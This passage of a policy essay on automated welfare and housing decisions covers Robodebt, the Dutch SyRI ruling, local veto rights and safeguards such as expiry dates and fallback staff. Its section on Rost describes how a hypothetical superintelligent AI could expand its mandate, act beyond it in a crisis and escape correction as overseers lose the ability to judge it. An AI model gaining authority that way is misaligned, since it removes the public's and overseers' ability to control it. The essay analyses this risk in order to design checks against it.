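Robodebt also made people disprove debts that the agency was supposed to prove. Austaxpolicy, an Australian site on tax and welfare policy, cites a 1984 court ruling that the burden of proof lay with the agency. According to the overview of the 2023 report by the Royal Commission, a government inquiry, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, people had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Anyone who did not answer, perhaps because the letter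 went to an old address, could get a debt based on averaging and a 10 per cent penalty. Some people confirmed the correct annual figure online without being warned that the software would then average it. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, raised concerns that averaging might not be lawful. In February 2015, a briefing to the minister, Scott Morrison, included the department's advice that the plan would need legislation. The proposal sent to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary. The Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected.

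The scheme had covered about 1,000 people until September 2016, when it began sending 20,000 letters a week, before anyone had properly evaluated the pilots. By January 2017 the press had reported many demonstrably wrong debts and a young man's suicide. When the Ombudsman investigated, the Department of Social Services gave him a new legal opinion in favour of averaging. It produced the 2014 advice only when he pressed, along with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. He reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules reflected the law, and ministers used his report against their critics from then on.

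Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears appeals against benefit decisions, set aside a number of debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department corrected those debts but kept averaging other people's income, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In August 2018 a law firm's draft advice said that averaging was not permissible, but nobody finalised or acted on it. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, which avoided a ruling. The Solicitor-General then advised that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt, and the government conceded the next case, brought by Deanna Amato. On 19 November 2019 a minister announced the end of debts based solely on averaging.

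By then, according to the Federal Court, the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It promised to repay the money and cancel the debts, and in 2021 it settled a class action for a further $112 million. At the time, the judge saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission later uncovered many thousands of documents and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The claimants used the documents to argue that officials had knowingly or recklessly abused their power. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement) [2026] FCA 1029* (2026) approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million before that claim went to trial. Of this, $475 million is compensation,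 which about 125,000 people had registered to share, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The package of measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion, but SBS puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a relative's death to which a Robodebt contributed. Payments on individual claims may continue until July 2028. A government can stop a system in a day, but it can't undo that kind of harm. Where mistakes can be this serious, the power to withdraw a system doesn't remove the need to prevent them.

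Benefits are a national matter in Australia, so no town lost authority in this case. The department took authority from parliament, by replacing its rule about actual fortnightly income, and from its own compliance officers. Several people outside the department saw the fault, but none of them could stop the scheme. Tribunal members could cancel only the debts in front of them. The Ombudsman could only recommend changes, and he depended on documents from the departments he was investigating. A court could have ruled on averaging itself, but the department avoided such a ruling as long as it could.

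### SyRI

Projects under the Dutch system SyRI (System Risk Indication) began when municipalities and national agencies formed a partnership and asked the minister of social affairs to run one, often on a whole neighbourhood. A foundation that handles benefit data for municipalities linked pseudonymised records from up to 17 categories, such as work, housing, debts and education, and compared them with a risk model. Analysts at the ministry's inspectorate examined the matches and sent the participating bodies reports on people who seemed worth investigating.

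Formally, SyRI was on the "inform" step of the authority ladder, since a report did not by itself stop anyone's benefit. The municipality kept its right to decide but handed over the choice of whom to suspect. The people who built the risk model controlled two of the five parts of a decision, the data and the threshold.

The Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, other civil society groups and two private individuals sued the state over its SyRI legislation, and a trade union federation joined them. The state argued that the legislation had enough privacy safeguards. In February 2020 The Hague District Court disagreed, ruling that the legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The court accepted that the state may use new technology against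 fraud. But the government had not disclosed the risk model even to the judges, so they could not check its claims about how SyRI worked. They also found that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, even though the report itself decided nothing.

Privacy First, one of the groups that sued, reports that Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit, and that the government did not appeal. Projects began only when local or national bodies asked for them, and municipalities could leave, so they had something close to a veto. But the law did not require anyone to tell residents that SyRI had processed their data or produced a report on them, so most did not know there was anything to object to.

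### How a temporary power becomes permanent

A higher level can gain authority for good without anyone deciding that it should. Rost examines this in the case of a hypothetical superintelligent AI that holds a limited mandate while towns, regions and states keep all other powers. He tests the arrangement on six counts:

- whether its authority is legitimate
- whether it has to answer for what it does
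- whether people can correct it or shut it down
- whether those it governs can contest its decisions
- whether it keeps to tasks that lower levels cannot do
- whether government could carry on if it failed

The arrangement must pass every test, and Rost finds that it fails at least four for reasons that better engineering would not remove. On the limits to the higher level's tasks, he describes three ways its mandate grows. Lower bodies see it do its first job well and freely give it others, each time by a proper vote. In a crisis it acts beyond its mandate, and people approve the action afterwards because it worked. The boundaries between tasks are also vague, so it can always argue that a neighbouring task is part of its own.

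Ordinary software can produce the same pattern. Dutch municipalities voluntarily asked for SyRI projects. Australia's government extended Robodebt from three financial years to eight in its mid-year budget updates of 2015 and 2016. For the rent office, a crisis might be a flood that leaves hundreds of families unable to pay. If the ministry switched on automatic rulings for three months, the backlog would disappear, and in the fourth month nobody would want to switch them off and be responsible for its return.

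Rost proposes a different remedy for each: constitutional limits that are hard to change, rules for crises written in advance, and an independent body to rule on boundaries. A town could use modest versions of all three. The council would vote separately on each new use of the system and fill in the five-part table each time. Emergency powers would end on a date set when they begin. An umpire appointed by neither the ministry nor the supplier would settle disputes about which cases the system covers.

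He writes that a much more capable higher level trivially satisfies the condition that lower levels must have shown they cannot do the job. This is true only if "cannot" means "cannot do it as well", which is not the standard in the EU's necessity test. The more realistic danger is that the council's standard rises. Residents who hear that the next town answers in two minutes may stop accepting a five-day wait, and the council will then have reason to tighten its definition of sufficient.

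Rost also doubts that advice can stay separate from authority when the gap in ability is very large. He starts with *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin kept the two separate, at least formally. The court let judges see a defendant's score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, and use it to inform a sentence but not determine it. It also required written warnings about the score's limits. Rost thinks this works because a judge can still reach an independent view of the defendant. If nobody could check an adviser's reasoning, an official could still refuse the advice but would have no grounds for doing so. Caseworkers already have a mild version of this problem, since those in the Los Angeles experiment could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one.

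Rost also warns that the checks on such a system would fail together. A central bank that explains itself badly still has to answer questions from legislators, who can also change its leadership. These checks all assume that overseers can judge the institution's performance, so a large enough gap in ability would disable them all at the same time. Robodebt shows that overseers can lose this ability even when the body they oversee is no more intelligent than they are. For several years, Cabinet, the Ombudsman and the public all relied on what two departments chose to tell them, and this disabled several separate checks.

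### A local right to refuse

The EU's yellow card allows an objection but not a veto, and some American lawyers want local bodies to have a stronger right. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, argue that systems that allocate welfare or housing exercise public power, so the people subject to them must authorise them through representative institutions. They draw on the early modern Protestant tradition that included Althusius. In their framework, tribal governments, tenant councils and other local institutions could approve or reject algorithmic tools in their own domains. A local government could also refuse federal money that requires it to use such a tool, because they treat the condition as a contract offer.

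American law gives states and local bodies some power to refuse. The Supreme Court has held that the federal government may not order state or local officials to run its programmes. In 2012 it also ruled that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their existing Medicaid money if they refused to expand that health programme. But towns have little constitutional protection from their own states, which can generally alter or abolish them, so a town that can refuse a federal order to use an AI system may have to accept the same system if its state requires it. A right to decline funding also does little for a town that can't pay for the service without it.

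*Ban or Restrict Local Government Use of Harmful AI Technologies*, from the AI Now Institute, an American research institute, advises local governments to avoid AI and algorithmic systems, especially for critical decisions about people's lives. AI Now argues that agencies overwhelmingly use such systems to reduce access to help, and that the harm persists even with the best precautions, as in Amsterdam. If a local agency uses them anyway, AI Now wants people to be able to opt out beforehand, learn afterwards how the system contributed to the decision, and appeal to a person who can correct the data.

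Robodebt supports AI Now's worry about critical decisions but also counts against a complete ban, which would have removed a useful tool along with a harmful use of it. For years, the same comparison of records had prompted compliance officers to check cases, and the worst damage came after the department removed those checks.

Trelleborg's software could answer far sooner than its caseworkers had, which matters to a family that needs the money. If the rent office refused all software, it would have to pay for more caseworkers or let people wait. Software that only approves clear cases would avoid much of that expense or delay at less risk.

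Local refusal can also make services unequal. If one town accepts a good system and its neighbour rejects it, families with the same arrears may wait two days in one and six weeks in the other. An opt-out can have a similar effect within a town, because people who read official letters carefully will use it more than people who don't. Parliament can limit the differences between towns by setting a deadline and a maximum error rate that each town must meet by whatever method it chooses. To limit the differences within a town, the office can send unusual cases to a caseworker without waiting for the applicant to ask.

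### Five safeguards against the record

Neither case had all the safeguards that people usually propose, and some that existed failed.

| Safeguard | Robodebt | SyRI |
|---|---|---|
| Local veto | No local body had a say, and the department consulted no outside welfare groups | Municipalities could stay out or leave, but residents had no say |
| Appeal to a person | The tribunal cancelled individual debts, and the department kept the rule | Most people did not know that there was a report on them |
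| Expiry date with fresh approval | The government extended the scheme instead of having to justify it again | The legislation stayed in force until a court ended it |
| Staff who can still do the work | Officers knew how to check a debt, but not at the volume the budget assumed | Local investigators still had to examine each report |
| Contract terms on data, changes and exit | Hardly tested, because the department ran the scheme itself | Hardly tested, because public bodies ran the system |

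A local veto protects the council, but SyRI shows that a council may want a system its residents would reject. The veto is still worth having because it lets a town keep a decision that belongs to it. It has to include the right to leave later without a penalty, since serious faults may only appear once the system is running. The tenants' panel that can stop a trial should also be able to stop the system after the trial ends.

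National laws often allow automated decisions only if people can appeal them, but Robodebt shows how little one successful appeal may change. An appeal needs to affect everyone with the same problem. If the rent office's panel overturns a refusal because the software counted a payment twice, the office should search for every other refusal with that fault and stop automatic rulings on such cases until it has fixed the cause. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing first-level tribunal decisions that have wider legal or policy implications. It also recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, open their rules to independent experts, and have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman. These measures make it harder for an agency to repeat an error after losing an appeal over it.

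If an AI system's authority expires unless the council renews it, the system's supporters have to win a vote to keep it. Suppose a council of 30 is evenly split. The 15 opponents don't have the votes to stop a system that runs indefinitely, but they can block the renewal of one whose authority lapses after two years. Rost's hypothetical arrangement requires periodic reauthorisation. He draws on the Roman dictatorship, an emergency office held for at most six months, and cites a study of emergency powers which found that the mechanisms for returning power tend to be weaker than those for granting it.

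An expiry date in September 2017 would probably not have ended Robodebt if the same ministers had decided on the renewal, because they were loudly defending it at the time. If parliament had decided, the government would have had to explain income averaging in public, which it had avoided since 2015. The people who run a system should therefore not decide whether to renew it, and they should have to present current figures on errors and successful appeals.

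Renewal becomes a formality if nobody can do the work without the system. When Robodebt's online platform failed, the department had to bring in many short-term and agency staff to handle enquiries. The rent office can keep its skills by having people rule on a random tenth of applications without the software. With 2,000 applications a year and 12 rulings a day, that takes one caseworker only about 17 days. Two caseworkers should share the work, because one may leave. Once or twice a year, the office should switch the system off for a full day and count how many applications are still waiting in the evening.

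Robodebt and SyRI offer little evidence about suppliers, so the argument for contract terms rests mostly on arithmetic. Suppose the software saves the town €20,000 a year, and leaving would cost €90,000 for converting records and training staff. Over a three-year renewal, the town would lose €150,000 by leaving, so the supplier could raise its price by almost €50,000 a year before leaving became cheaper. If the town kept its records in a usable format and its staff in practice at working without the software, leaving might cost only €15,000, and the supplier could raise its price by just under €25,000 a year.

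The contract should give the town its applications, the system's outputs and the staff's corrections in a format that another program can read. The supplier should announce each new version in advance and keep the tested one running until the town has repeated the shadow trial, because a new version can change who gets help even if the council has changed nothing. After the town gives notice, the supplier should keep the service running for perhaps six months at the old price and hand over the thresholds and their documentation. The town should settle these terms before it signs, because it will have much less bargaining power once its caseworkers have gone.
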